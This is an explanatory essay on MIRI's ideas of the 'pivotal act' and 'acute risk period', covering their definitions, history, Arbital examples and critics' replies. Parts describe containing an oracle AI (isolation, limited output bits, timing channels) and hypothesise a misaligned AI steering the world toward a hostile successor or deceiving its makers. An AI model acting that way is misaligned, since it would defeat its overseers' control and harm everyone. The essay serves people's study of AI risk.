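# Pivotal Acts and the Acute Risk Period

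## The problem the idea answers, and where the term came from

In writing about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, a pivotal act is an action that changes the situation so much, and so durably, that humanity is no longer in danger from whoever next builds an unsafe system. The acute risk period is the period of danger that such an act would end. Both terms come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and the idea is mainly Eliezer Yudkowsky's, who co-founded MIRI in 2000. Many people who share his worry about AI think that a single act could not end the danger, or that nobody should plan one.

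### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. In this debate, the term usually means a more powerful system, one that could change the course of the world, for instance by designing technology that human engineers could not. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every domain. Yudkowsky sees no reason for progress to stop at the human level. His example is AlphaZero, a program that surpassed all human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself.

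Arbital's *Value achievement dilemma* defines the alignment problem as how to create AIs such that running them produces acceptably good outcomes for the world. Arbital is an online reference site for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the material on AI. "Acceptably good" can be a low bar. In *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect disaster, Yudkowsky (2022) wrote that he would take a powerful AGI that completes one enormous engineering task with a less than fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He counts alignment as solved if anyone survives.

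An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A large death toll alone does not make an event existential. One example in Arbital's *Pivotal act* is a mass malfunction in which robotic cars deliberately run over pedestrians. Humanity would recover, so this would not be an existential catastrophe.

### The problem, step by step

Even if one developer builds an aligned AGI and nobody dies, every other developer is still working, and the first success doesn't make their systems safe. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a sponge, which is perfectly safe, but building one does not stop a competitor from destroying the world six months later.

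Two researchers who share much of his worry have given the best-known replies. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, wrote two essays against the idea in 2022. Paul Christiano co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, a key technique behind ChatGPT. He headed safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026, and now leads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

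The reasoning that leads to a pivotal act has six steps, and people contest some of them much more than others.

1. An AGI that its makers have failed to align could kill everyone, or put the future permanently beyond human control. Critch agrees. So does Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, who thinks this much likelier than humanity killing itself with destructive physical technologies. They do not all give the same odds: Yudkowsky expects near-certain death on the current course, while Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at something like a coin flip if developers build as fast and as easily as they can. A more basic objection comes from outside this circle, in The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters*, where the complaint is that much of Yudkowsky's case makes sense only if machines wake up.

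2. The ability to build such a system spreads. The chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so weaker and weaker actors become able to do it. Yudkowsky's figure is that two years after the leading developer gains the capability to destroy the world, five others will have it. That is a guess, and its pace is easier to dispute than its direction.

3. One developer's safe AGI does not, merely by existing, prevent the next developer's unsafe one. Critch (2022), in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, accepts this with an amendment: the question is whether the world lets the other projects continue, and the first group is only one part of the world. A commenter under his essay disputed the step itself, because a safe AGI might strengthen defenses, deter attackers and help rivals to bargain. The same discussion also brought the concession that a careful project might lose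 its lead to careless ones.

4. If the big developers all agree to hold back, they delay the danger without removing it, unless progress in computer hardware and software stops across the whole Earth. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a proposal to attempt very nearly that, with global enforcement, restrictions on research and a halt that could last decades. The dispute here is about feasibility. Even on the proposal's own assessment, neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree.

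5. Somebody therefore has to change the situation itself, while the actors with AGI are still few. Critch accepts that humanity needs a large change of course. Others doubt that safety arrives in one piece. In the discussion under Raemon's *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* (2022), a post on LessWrong (the forum where much of this debate takes place), one critic compared AI with a nuclear power plant, which engineers make safe mostly with many layers of defense.

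6. No use of AI that is weak enough to be safe by default is strong enough to change the situation this much. So the builders of the first AGI must do it, with that AGI, in one act. This step draws the most opposition. Critch rejects it, and Christiano doubts that a single act by an aligned AI is the only way.

The last step doesn't follow from the five before it alone. Someone could accept all five and still hope that governments will do the job once they see enough evidence, which is roughly Critch's hope. A commenter on his essay thought this was the biggest crux, since people who expect the United Nations, or "humanity", to be open to persuasion mostly don't favor unilateral acts, while people who do favor them have given up on persuading anyone in time. If that is right, the argument depends as much on a forecast about politics as on any claim about technology.

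The six steps rest on a longer-term view that Yudkowsky shares with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014). They hold that intelligent life from Earth has two stable end states. It can go extinct, in which case new intelligent life probably never arises here. Or it can become superintelligent, spread through the universe and stay that way, keeping whatever goals it had when it reached that state. The present is neither, so it must eventually give way to one of them. Arbital therefore sets two conditions for any plan to avoid the alignment problem instead of solving it. The plan must be easier or safer than the easiest useful form of alignment, and it must open a clear path to a good outcome if it works. Making people much smarter, so that they can solve alignment themselves, might meet both.

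The sixth step raises a worry, because whoever can stop every other AGI project on Earth would have a great deal of power. Bostrom also supplied two terms for discussing this worry. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead, in technology and other areas, sufficient for complete world domination. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level.

### A short history of the term

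Yudkowsky wrote up the term on Arbital in 2015. He marked it as a guarded term, asking others not to stretch its meaning, and tied it to the idea of a limited AI. An AI that could do one thing and little else would be far safer to build than an unrestricted one, so the question was which single accomplishment would be valuable enough to make such an AI worth building.

The companion term, "acute risk period," appeared in print two years later. In December 2017, MIRI (2017) published a fundraising appeal. In its strategy section, MIRI worked backward in eight steps from a good long-run future to the research it was doing at the time. The third step is the end of the acute risk period. The text does not use the phrase "pivotal act," but it describes a project that uses a narrowly capable AGI to end the danger, which is plainly the same idea.

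For some years, few people outside MIRI's circle seem to have used either phrase. Raemon recalled first hearing "pivotal act" in 2020, five years after Yudkowsky defined it, and hearing it much more often after MIRI published a series of long written debates in late 2021. He suspected that most people had picked up the term from context and never read the definition. One of his commenters was 95% sure that the "AI alignment researchers" whose usage Arbital's article describes were about half a dozen people talking in MIRI's office. Both accounts are impressions, but they are consistent with a small group's shorthand spreading into a larger discussion without its definition.

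In the debates of 2021, Yudkowsky argued with people who doubted many of his views, among them Christiano and the AI researchers Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah. Soares also took part, as did Rob Bensinger, a MIRI colleague who has often explained the organization's views in public and who defended the pivotal-act frame against its critics. In the last of the logs, Shah and Yudkowsky returned to Yudkowsky's argument with Ngo. Another log has the term "pivotal act" in its title and was published on 21 February 2022, according to LessWrong's tag page *Pivotal acts*. While the series was coming out, the definition of "pivotal" in Arbital's article also changed to cover only good events, where it had previously included the destruction of the world.

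Most of the arguments that people still cite date from the two months between 19 April and 19 June 2022. Critch's first essay opened the exchange by claiming that a laboratory does harm merely by intending to shut down its rivals by force. In early June, Yudkowsky insisted in *AGI Ruin* that a pivotal act was necessary, and gave "burn all GPUs" (the chips that run most AI) as his stock example. He added that he did not advocate doing this, and that it stood in for the real answer as a mild overestimate of how much power an act would need. On 7 June, Raemon complained that the term was being used loosely. On 17 June, Critch (2022) argued in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* that many institutions could bring about the needed change together. Christiano replied to Yudkowsky on 19 June.

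MIRI later put its own edition of *AGI Ruin* on its website, with slightly different wording. Yudkowsky had first written that the holders of AGI must execute a "pivotal act", which MIRI's edition changes to "pivotal use". Similarly, "there are no pivotal weak acts" became "there are no pivotal weak uses". But "pivotal act" still appears a few paragraphs later.

By then MIRI had also changed its own work, scaling back its ambitions in alignment research while it rethought its strategy in 2021 and 2022, and later hiring for a technical governance team (MIRI, 2024). In 2023 Soares became president and Malo Bourgon became chief executive, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

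The term stayed in use, at least on LessWrong and its sister forums. Several essays from March 2025 link to Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, and a post of 27 May 2026 on enhancing human thinking with brain–computer interfaces links to Raemon's clarification. These links are evidence that one community still uses the term, but of little else.

Policy writers have meanwhile addressed the same problem by proposing halts and treaties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* starts from a premise much like Yudkowsky's, that anyone who builds a superintelligence, anywhere, threatens everyone. Its solution is an agreement between states that does not depend on an AGI. The shared vocabulary can mislead. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) uses "acute risk mitigation" for a possible first stage of a halt, the emergency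 response once there is evidence that some AI system may cause a catastrophe. In MIRI's usage, the acute risk period ends only when the emergency is over for good, so a halt that could lapse would not end it.

In 2026 the worry reached a much wider public, again mostly without the term. In his lectures that year, Christiano argued that developers should probably slow down now so that they are able to stop later, when it matters. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported that Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari had called for a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Whether such a pause would count as pivotal depends on how long it lasts and what people do with the time.

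### One example of each

One example of a pivotal act on Arbital is an AI with narrow abilities making working copies of fifty researchers inside a computer and running them at ten thousand times normal speed. The copies get about 27 years for every day that passes outside. They may still fail to solve alignment, but they have time to check their work and are no longer racing the rest of the world at equal speed.

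Now suppose that someone cures cancer. Millions of people live who would have died, and the next AGI project carries on as before.

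## Yudkowsky's strict definition and the line between pivotal and merely helpful

Yudkowsky's Arbital article defines pivotal acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later." By then, in his view, intelligent life from Earth will have either gone extinct or reached superintelligence. An event today will still matter that far ahead only if it helps decide which of these happens, or what goals the superintelligence keeps. A cure for cancer has no obvious bearing on either, so it isn't pivotal under this definition.

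Nobody can run the billion-year test, so Yudkowsky also gives a more practical one. A pivotal act upsets the current gameboard, either by decisively settling a win or by drastically raising its probability. Winning means, roughly, that the future comes to hold most of the value it could have held. One can check whether an event upsets the board by comparing the best strategies before and after it. Before anyone makes fifty fast-running computer copies of researchers, a careful AI project has to keep pace with careless ones. Afterwards, its best move is probably to guard the computer and let the copies work. A cancer cure would not change any AI project's best strategy.

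### The revision of November 2021

Until 16 November 2021, the article used "pivotal" for any event that settled a win or a loss, drastically changed the probability of either, or changed the conditions under which people would later win or lose. Its list of pivotal events began with a badly aligned AI taking over the universe. One participant in that autumn's debates found this confusing. For example, how hard pivotal acts are depends heavily on whether destroying the world counts as one, since that looks drastically easier than saving it. Yudkowsky had suggested "pivotal achievement" for the good events, but hardly anyone used the phrase. With his agreement, the participant rewrote the page to call the bad events existential catastrophes and to use "astronomically significant event" for good and bad together.

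The rewrite also dropped the clause about changing the conditions for a later win or loss. Suppose a government discovers a way to disable every large computer on Earth, and its rivals start fighting over the discovery. That changes everyone's strategy without clearly improving anyone's prospects, so it was pivotal only under the old wording. Arbital still describes copying the fifty researchers as a change in the major determinants of winning, a remnant of the old clause. Under the new wording, that act has to qualify by how much it raises the probability of a win, which is the vaguest part of the definition.

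### Why the term is guarded

The page *Guarded definition* describes how someone who expects pressure to stretch a concept can reserve a word for its narrow sense. Stretching that word is then an unusually strong discourtesy. In the page's example, Alice argues that supermarket shoppers are engaged in natural selection because they are part of nature and select food, so a program in evolutionary biology should fund her study of them. Bob's group gives up on the phrase and adopts "ecologically natural selection" for birds breeding in the wild. If Alice then argues that supermarkets are ecologically natural too, Bob's group has no term left for the narrow sense.

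Yudkowsky expected the pressure to stretch the word "pivotal" to come from people who want support for work they already know how to do. He imagines a funder who worries that advanced AI will wipe out humanity and starts offering grants for "AI safety." Researchers could apply with a paper on robotic cars putting truckers out of work, or on who is liable when a factory machine crushes a worker. These papers are much easier than working out how to make an AI safe when it is smarter than its makers. An applicant can still claim a connection to the funder's worry by arguing that unemployment slows economic growth, slower growth makes countries more hostile, and hostile countries find it harder to avoid an AI arms race.

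Every link in that chain may hold, but Yudkowsky objects that the effect at the end is small, because many other inputs contribute at each step. To use invented figures, if truckers' unemployment accounts for 2% of a change in world growth, growth for 5% of the hostility between countries, and hostility for 10% of the chance of an arms race, then truckers' unemployment accounts for one part in ten thousand of that chance. He calls the argument a bait and switch because it takes the importance that AI safety gets from events with large, direct effects on the whole future and attaches it to a problem that is one input among many.

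Several readers disliked the effort to guard the term's meaning. In the comments under *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, one wrote that nobody can make something rude by declaring it so, since rudeness depends on much wider agreement. This reader stopped partway through the article, annoyed by its many synonyms and deprecated terms. Another blamed the term itself, arguing that "pivotal act" sounds like something a journalist might make up, so people feel free to use it loosely, whereas a duller term such as "gigayear benefit" would make them look up the definition. Raemon thought people who dislike the concept should stop using the term instead of watering it down.

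The complaint about wording seems right. People can follow a rule of courtesy only if they know it exists, and a phrase made of two ordinary English words doesn't suggest that there is one. But the complaint applies only to the label, and the distinction Yudkowsky wanted to protect could be kept under another name.

### The cases

Yudkowsky's most detailed example of something safe but not pivotal is a machine that proves theorems. In Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, two characters, Alice and Bob, discuss how to make a very capable AI safe by restricting it. (Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory is the standard foundation of mathematics.) Alice proposes an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. Bob asks what happens if its makers get its goals wrong. Alice then suggests sealing the computer in a chamber on the Moon with one radio link, running the AI inside three layers of simulation,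 limiting its answers to a few bits, and fixing when it answers so that it can't send signals through timing.

With so few bits, the most useful question Alice can think of is which of two policies would better get the world out of danger. Bob objects that an AI with the wrong goals could use even that answer to steer the world toward a hostile successor. So Alice instead proposes a machine that only produces proofs of theorems chosen in advance. A separate program checks each proof and outputs a 1 or a 0, and thermite then destroys the checker.

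Bob agrees that this might be safe but says that it is now useless. Alice says that it could advance mathematics beyond what people could do in two hundred years. Bob answers that it would put MIRI's own research ahead by perhaps a week or a month, because most of the work is thinking up the right theorems rather than proving them. If the machine also suggested theorems, it would be more useful, but it would regain a wide channel for influencing the design of future AIs. Bob's estimate is offhand and covers only one institute's research at the time. Another research program might have gained more from fast proofs.

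Yudkowsky accepts that the theorem prover could become pivotal. He writes on Arbital that if somebody thought of a clever use for it that put the world on a direct path to winning, MIRI would make it a high research priority. The prover does not qualify now because nobody has such a plan. Whether something is pivotal therefore depends partly on what people know how to do with it, which is awkward for a word meant to describe effects a billion years away.

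The rest of the non-pivotal list, which needs less argument, includes proving the Riemann hypothesis (a famous unsolved problem in mathematics) and making a billion dollars on the stock market. Yudkowsky also mentions two perfectly safe "AIs" that can't do anything pivotal, Google Maps and a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it. He considers the replies that Google Maps helps alignment researchers get to work faster and that the rock could smash a hostile superintelligence's casing, and gives both as examples of the strained arguments the guard is meant to stop.

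Copying the fifty researchers is the main example of a pivotal act. The AI can design and build molecular-scale machinery, but its makers have kept it from modeling human minds in any detail. They ask it for a device that scans human brains and runs them at high speed with as little error as possible, and it finds a way to do this without simulating whole brains as test cases.

Yudkowsky counts this as pivotal because the genie, his term for such an AI, would make the only uploads in the world, whereas the theorem prover adds to mathematics that many people are already producing. He thinks that decades or centuries of unhurried research could by themselves make the difference between an AI that achieves nearly all of the possible value and one that achieves nearly none. Because the researchers might fail, a pivotal act can still be followed by a loss.

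Brain scanning is also on his list of catastrophes, in a case where a complete, detailed scan of one human brain reveals the brain's algorithms and quickly leads to a brain-like AI with the wrong values. The two cases involve closely related technology but differ in what people learn from the scan and who acts on it first.

Yudkowsky places human intelligence enhancement at three points on the scale. It is potentially pivotal if the best enhanced people become qualitatively and significantly smarter than the smartest unenhanced people. It isn't pivotal if it is extremely expensive, adds the equivalent of five IQ points, and doesn't work reliably on people who are already very smart. A widely used gene therapy that brings everyone up to an IQ of at least 120 is borderline. About one person in eleven already scores that high, so the therapy would give the world many more capable people without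 producing anyone beyond the present range. Yudkowsky doesn't explain his verdicts here, but they fit the idea that alignment is a problem for the very best minds, and that adding more good minds would help less than producing better ones.

The other borderline case is a unified world government with a powerful system for monitoring dangerous technologies. Yudkowsky again gives no reason for the classification. Such a government could clearly prevent a great deal of harm, and it comes close to what Bostrom calls a singleton. But it could also collapse or change its policies, and it would still need to solve the alignment problem. Whether it is pivotal seems to depend on how long it lasts and what it does in that time, and the description specifies neither.

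### The deck of cards

In the same Arbital article, Yudkowsky explains the definition with a model in which someone deals cards from a deck. The aces are superintelligences and the other cards are lesser technologies. A red ace is a good superintelligence and a black ace is a bad one. The dealing continues until an ace of either color appears or some other card stops the game.

The model is partly an answer to people who say companies will build voice assistants instead of general AI because that is what consumers want. In the model, a voice assistant is a non-ace. Companies can draw any number of non-aces and the dealing continues, because research keeps producing more powerful systems.

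In a well-shuffled deck, each ace is equally likely to come before all the others. If there are *R* red aces and *B* black ones, the chance that the first ace is red is therefore

*R* / (*R* + *B*).

The formula doesn't depend on the number of other cards or the speed of dealing. An ordinary deck has 52 cards and four aces, two of them red, so the chance is 50%. On average the first ace turns up at card 10.6. Adding 48 non-aces moves that average to card 20.2 but leaves the chance at 50%. The table applies the formula to the kinds of card that Yudkowsky describes.

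| Change to the deck | Chance that the first ace is red | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Deal 1% slower or faster | 50% before and after | Not astronomically significant |
| Add or remove non-aces | 50% before and after | Not astronomically significant |
| Among 100 aces, turn one from black to red | 50% to 51% | Highly desirable, not pivotal |
| Among 10 aces, turn eight from black to red | 10% to 90% | Pivotal |
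| Play a joker that prevents all further aces | No ace ever appears | Astronomically significant, not necessarily good |

The game continues after the pivotal card. Someone still has to draw an ace, which has a one in ten chance of being black. Yudkowsky uses this to illustrate the fifty researchers, whose work improves the odds without settling the result. The joker ends the game, but it also rules out a red ace, so humanity might lose most of what a good superintelligence could have brought.

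Slowing the deal matters only if the colors change in the meantime. Suppose an ace gets its color when it is dealt, the chance of red starts at 10%, and alignment research adds half a percentage point every month. At one card a month, the first ace arrives after 10.6 months on average, and the chance that it is red is 15.3%. At half the speed, the chance is 20.6%. Dealing 1% slower adds about 0.05 percentage points. If research adds nothing, the chance is 10% at any speed. The value of delay therefore comes entirely from what people do with the extra time, which is the main difficulty with the looser sense of the term.

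The formula also assumes a shuffled deck, but real aces may not come in random order. Arbital has a separate page arguing that aligning an advanced AI takes extra code and testing, so a careful project finishes later than a careless one. In the model, the red aces then lie deeper in the deck. With one red ace and one black, a shuffled deck gives even odds of drawing the red ace first, but if the black ace always lies above the red one, the chance is zero. Holding back only the careless projects would then help a great deal, even though it wouldn't change any ace's color. This is consistent with the definition, since a card that reorders the deck changes the chance of winning. But the share of red aces is the wrong measure when careful projects take longer.

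A more basic assumption is that the first powerful AI decides the outcome. People who expect several powerful AIs to arrive at around the same time, each limiting what the others can do, wouldn't accept this.

### What an act has to pass

The definition and the cases together imply four tests, although Yudkowsky doesn't list them. The effect must be large, as the cards show. It must be direct, meaning the act itself produces the change without passing through many other causes. It must last, or lead to something that lasts, because a billion years would erase any temporary gain. And it must leave a clear path to a good outcome.

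The size and durability tests follow from the definition itself, but the directness test does not, because an act that works through a dozen intermediate steps could still make an enormous difference a billion years later. Yudkowsky uses indirectness as a sign that an argument for something's importance is probably strained. That is sensible, but a strained argument for an effect doesn't show that the effect is small.

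The clear path is also one of two requirements for an alternative to aligned AI in Arbital's discussion of the value achievement dilemma, the problem of how life from Earth can achieve most of its potential value, whether through AI or by other means. The other is that the alternative must be easier or safer than the easiest pivotal form of the alignment problem. It therefore has to compete with a limited Task AGI, one that carries out a few set tasks and so prevents later AI projects from destroying the world. Being easier than building a superintelligence that people could trust with the whole future isn't enough.

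Alice's designs fail the test in different ways. The theorem prover is probably safer than a Task AGI but provides no way to carry out a pivotal act. An oracle that answers its first question by writing the code for a genie does provide one, but Bob points out that it is no easier to build safely than the genie. He argues similarly that if a question-answering AI is only 0.01% safer than an AI that can act in the world, or 99.9% as hard to build, that advantage doesn't make up for what its makers lose by restricting it.

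Besides people with enhanced intelligence, Arbital mentions groups of 64 people linked by brain–computer interfaces, which might pass if they are both able and willing to solve alignment. The double test doesn't determine whether either is easier to achieve than a Task AGI, since that depends on neuroscience and engineering.

Nothing in these tests refers to force. In *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are*, Johannes Mayer (2023) complains that people hear the term and think of a dystopian use of AGI to take over the world. He counts as pivotal any act that takes humanity out of the danger zone and into a position from which it can flourish. By this definition, eating ten bananas in sixty seconds would be pivotal if it prevented misaligned AGI forever, and so would writing an article so clear and so widely shared that its readers could hardly build a misaligned AGI by accident.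 He also treats whether an act is pivotal as a fact about the plan and the world. A planner can therefore be wrong about it, and intending an act to be pivotal doesn't make it so.

Mayer's definition is stricter than Arbital's. He says a pivotal act must save humanity "with a very high probability." The card that moves the odds from 10% to 90% might pass, but one that moves them from 10% to 60% probably wouldn't, even though it makes winning six times as likely. Arbital's definition requires only a drastic increase, so the second card could well count as pivotal there.

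### Where the line falls

Yudkowsky gives one clear case on each side of the line, a gain of one percentage point and a gain of eighty, but doesn't say where between them an act becomes pivotal. This omission matters for a guarded term, because arguments about whether an act is pivotal will mostly concern acts in the middle.

It isn't even clear how to measure an act's effect. Raising the chance of a win from 1% to 10% adds nine percentage points, as does raising it from 90% to 99%. Someone who cares about the relative increase will strongly prefer the first act, which makes a win ten times as likely, while the second makes it only a tenth more likely. Someone who cares about the remaining risk will prefer the second, which cuts that risk to a tenth of what it was. The acts are equal in terms of odds, the ratio of the chance of winning to the chance of losing, because both multiply the odds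 by 11. Going from 10% to 90% multiplies the odds by 81, and going from 50% to 51% multiplies them by about 1.04. Yudkowsky's two examples differ greatly on every measure, so they don't help in choosing one.

The choice matters for people as pessimistic as Yudkowsky. If the chance of survival is close to zero, an act that raised it to 10% would be enormously valuable, but everyone would probably still die.

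Vagueness alone is not a strong objection. Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk, which *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes, includes outcomes that "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of life from Earth, and "drastically" is no more exact. But extinction, the main example of an existential catastrophe, qualifies wherever anyone draws the line. Pivotal acts have no equally settled example, because nobody has performed one and people disagree about what the candidates would achieve.

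A more serious objection is that the strict definition gives the same label to outcomes of vastly different value. Yudkowsky's argument for concentrating on pivotal acts begins with what he calls the obvious utilitarian argument, that doing something with a big positive impact is better than doing something with a small one. By that standard, reducing the chance that everyone dies by one percentage point is a big impact. With eight billion people alive, it saves 80 million lives in expectation, before counting the future generations that the billion-year test is about. Yudkowsky does call the one-point card "highly desirable," but he labels it "not pivotal," as he does a billion dollars made on the stock market, which is worth vastly less on his own reckoning.

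The label also fits cumulative gains awkwardly. Eighty cards that each moved the odds by one point would together do what the pivotal card does, yet none of them would be pivotal. Yudkowsky and his critics mainly disagree about whether such gains are available and whether they add up. Mayer partly resolves the awkwardness by noting that any sequence of actions can have its own name. If a plan of many small actions over a long time would save humanity with very high probability, he counts the whole plan as the pivotal act. This preserves the definition, but a lone contributor to the plan is still doing something merely helpful.

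A critic in the discussion under *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* thought that the line between pivotal and non-pivotal acts does harm because it puts an artificial break in a continuous range of actions. In this view, the distinction leads people to divide AI systems into strong ones that can perform pivotal acts and weak ones that can't, and then to divide tools for understanding AI into those that work on strong systems and those that work only on weak ones. The critic also issued a challenge to name a pivotal act from the past three billion years.

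A defender of the term replied that AGI is a new kind of event with its own causes, so the absence of precedents is weak evidence about it. That is a fair answer to the challenge to name precedents, since there are few possible examples besides the advent of human intelligence. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about categories, because even if AGI is wholly unprecedented, the effects of different actions on its outcome could still vary by degree.

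### What the line is for

Yudkowsky defends the line on practical grounds. He writes on Arbital that if people could put solid numbers on how much each project raises the chance of a good future, they could compare those numbers and wouldn't need to reason about what is pivotal. He thinks they can't produce such numbers, so they need a rougher way to choose what to work on.

He adds a reason to expect that people will choose badly without one. When something hugely important is neglected, a barrier such as fear often keeps people away from it. A researcher who tries to describe an AI that can modify itself and provably keep its goals may make no progress, while one who writes about robotic cars and unemployment knows in advance that the paper can be finished. If vague claims of relevance are enough, the second kind of work will win the funding, and money meant for AI safety will pay for research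 that academics would have done anyway.

This defense works well against the cases he had in mind. Suppose honest estimates of a project's effect are often wrong by five points in either direction. An applicant who claims to raise humanity's chances by one point can't show that the project helps, and it may do harm. An eighty-point claim would still leave a large benefit after an error of that size. So when estimates are this unreliable, it makes sense to ask for effects much larger than the likely error.

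But larger claims come with larger errors. An estimate that a plan would raise the chance of survival by eighty percentage points depends on guesses about whether the AI would work, how other countries would react and what would happen next, and it could be wrong by nearly all of the eighty. Someone who compares many grand plans and picks the one with the highest estimate is also likely to pick one whose estimate is too high. Wishful thinking is a risk here too, because a person who hopes to save the world has a motive to see a pivotal act in a plan that is merely dramatic.

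Looking for pivotal acts first is also different from working on nothing else. Suppose a researcher can choose between a sure gain of one point and a long shot at a gain of eighty. The long shot has the higher expected gain only if its chance of success is above one in eighty. At one in fifty its expected gain is 1.6 points, and at one in two hundred it is 0.4. Knowing that the long shot would be pivotal isn't enough to settle the choice, because "pivotal" describes the value of success, not its probability.

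Yudkowsky partly allows for this. He grants that the problem of self-modifying agents may be too hard to make progress on, but says that even then the robotic-cars paper makes sense only if no neglected, tractable project would do more for the long-run outcome. That condition is the right one, but it sets no threshold for how much more a project must do, so a neglected project that adds one point would beat the robotic-cars paper just as a pivotal one would. The condition therefore supports his case against that paper, but his preference for pivotal acts over solid one-point gains needs a further premise, that somebody has a realistic chance of carrying out a pivotal act.

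## The acute risk period and MIRI's plan for ending it

The 2017 appeal that set out MIRI's eight steps used the phrase "acute risk period" without defining it. Rob Bensinger defined it in 2022, in the comments under Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022), an essay on how to run an AGI project safely.

### When the period begins and ends

Bensinger defined the acute risk period as the time when someone might destroy the world once they work out how to build AGI, or once hardware becomes powerful enough. It ends when humanity has made sure that nobody can destroy the world with AGI. The stable period follows and lasts until humanity has worked out how to make the long-term future go well.

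Bensinger was correcting Mitchell Porter, a commenter who thought that the acute risk period was the time before people know how to align an AI, and that the stable period would start once alignment theory had matured. By Bensinger's definition, the acute risk period continues even if a laboratory publishes a reliable alignment method, because a careless competitor could ignore it. To end the period, somebody still has to build an aligned AGI and use it to carry out a pivotal act.

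It is harder to say when the acute risk period starts than when it ends. Yudkowsky thinks that in the best case there will be three months to two years when people can build AGI and scale it to dangerous levels, but so few groups have it that they can all decide not to scale it that far. His account suggests that the period starts late and hasn't begun yet, because nobody can yet build a system that would destroy the world.

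But Bensinger's wording also fits the years before anyone has AGI, since he worries that whoever succeeds first may destroy the world soon afterwards. MIRI argued in 2017 that a significant chance of an existential catastrophe from AGI over the next few decades would already force people to respond under time pressure, which also fits a period that starts before AGI.

MIRI doesn't seem to have given a starting date for the acute risk period, but its staff write as if it is under way. In the fall of 2023, most of its researchers answered a poll on when AGI would arrive, and the median answer was nine years. More recently, MIRI has said it would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two. It describes the present as an emergency that its own efforts failed to prevent.

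The earlier start also fits MIRI's use of the term better. If the period begins only with the first AGI, a successful worldwide ban would prevent the period instead of ending it. But MIRI has talked about ending the period while no AGI exists. So the most useful definition is the time when somebody could destroy the world soon after learning to build AGI, and nothing reliably prevents them from doing so.

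### Why ending the danger comes first

MIRI built its outline by asking how a good long-run future would most likely come about, then asking the same question about each answer until it reached something people could work on in 2017. At least two readers mistook the resulting list for MIRI's own plan of action. Bensinger explained in *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* that the list was a forecast of how things would most likely go if they went well, and that MIRI was not trying to build an AGI itself.

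Such a forecast can be the most likely story and still be improbable. If each of the seven later steps occurs in 80% of the good futures that contain the steps before it, the whole list describes only 21% of good futures, although it may still be more common than any other single route. MIRI allowed for this and thought that less likely routes also deserved some resources.

Step 1 is a good long-run future for all sentient beings. MIRI thought people could say very little with confidence about what this would look like or how to achieve it. Anyone who rushed to make one idea of the best future permanent would probably get the idea wrong and make mistakes in carrying it out.

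A good future therefore requires step 2, a stable period in which people can improve their judgment and solve the full alignment problem for AGIs that act on their own. That period requires step 3, an end to the acute risk period, because people who expect a catastrophe soon can't take their time.

This argument depends on the decision being irreversible. If people could correct a bad choice about the long-term future, a hasty choice would do much less harm. But a superintelligence that permanently keeps its original goals would give people no second attempt.

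Critics in the discussion under Yudkowsky's essay objected to the order of the steps. Bensinger had distinguished two standards of alignment there. An AGI meets the lower standard if its operators can safely have it do something like put two strawberries on a plate, identical at the cellular but not the molecular level. The higher standard is that they can safely have it carry out coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's proposal that a superintelligence should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. Bensinger thought that ending the acute risk period requires roughly the lower standard, and that CEV could wait until the stable period.

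Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, thought the higher standard might be easier to reach. She reasoned that the general concept of an agent's utility function, a measure of how much the agent wants each outcome, probably has a fairly short mathematical description, while "put a strawberry on a plate without undesirable side effects" doesn't, because so much depends on what counts as undesirable.

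Yudkowsky replied that CEV would be unnecessary if people had a utility function and knew what it was. In practice, an AI's makers would have to learn what people want while the AI was still weak, then trust the result when it was strong enough to bring about outcomes that nobody had considered. They couldn't check the result by asking people, because a strong AI could fool them.

Bensinger conceded that the strawberry standard isn't necessarily easier in principle than CEV. But he argued that nobody could get CEV running within a few months or years of the first AGI, when somebody else might destroy the world. The order of the steps therefore depends on that deadline as much as on difficulty.

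Porter wanted to remove the deadline by working out the theory of CEV before AGI arrives and spreading it widely, so that whoever succeeded first would know what to do. Bensinger said he could imagine endorsing this if he were confident that AGI was more than two hundred years away, but he thought eight or twenty-five years was more realistic. He also expected full alignment to take decades of experience with working AGIs, since the early ones would have bugs. If he is right, theory worked out beforehand cannot close the gap between the first AGI and the first fully aligned one. Porter called Bensinger's expectation a guess and expected AI systems to help finish the theory.

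Neither of them could show how long CEV would take, but Bensinger's reply didn't depend on an estimate. He argued that ending the danger wouldn't oblige anyone to wait. If CEV turned out to be easy, people could carry it out soon after the pivotal act, and if it turned out to be hard, they would have time to work on it. The drawback is that somebody would hold the power to stop everyone else in the meantime, and Porter thought that any such group would become a kind of world government.

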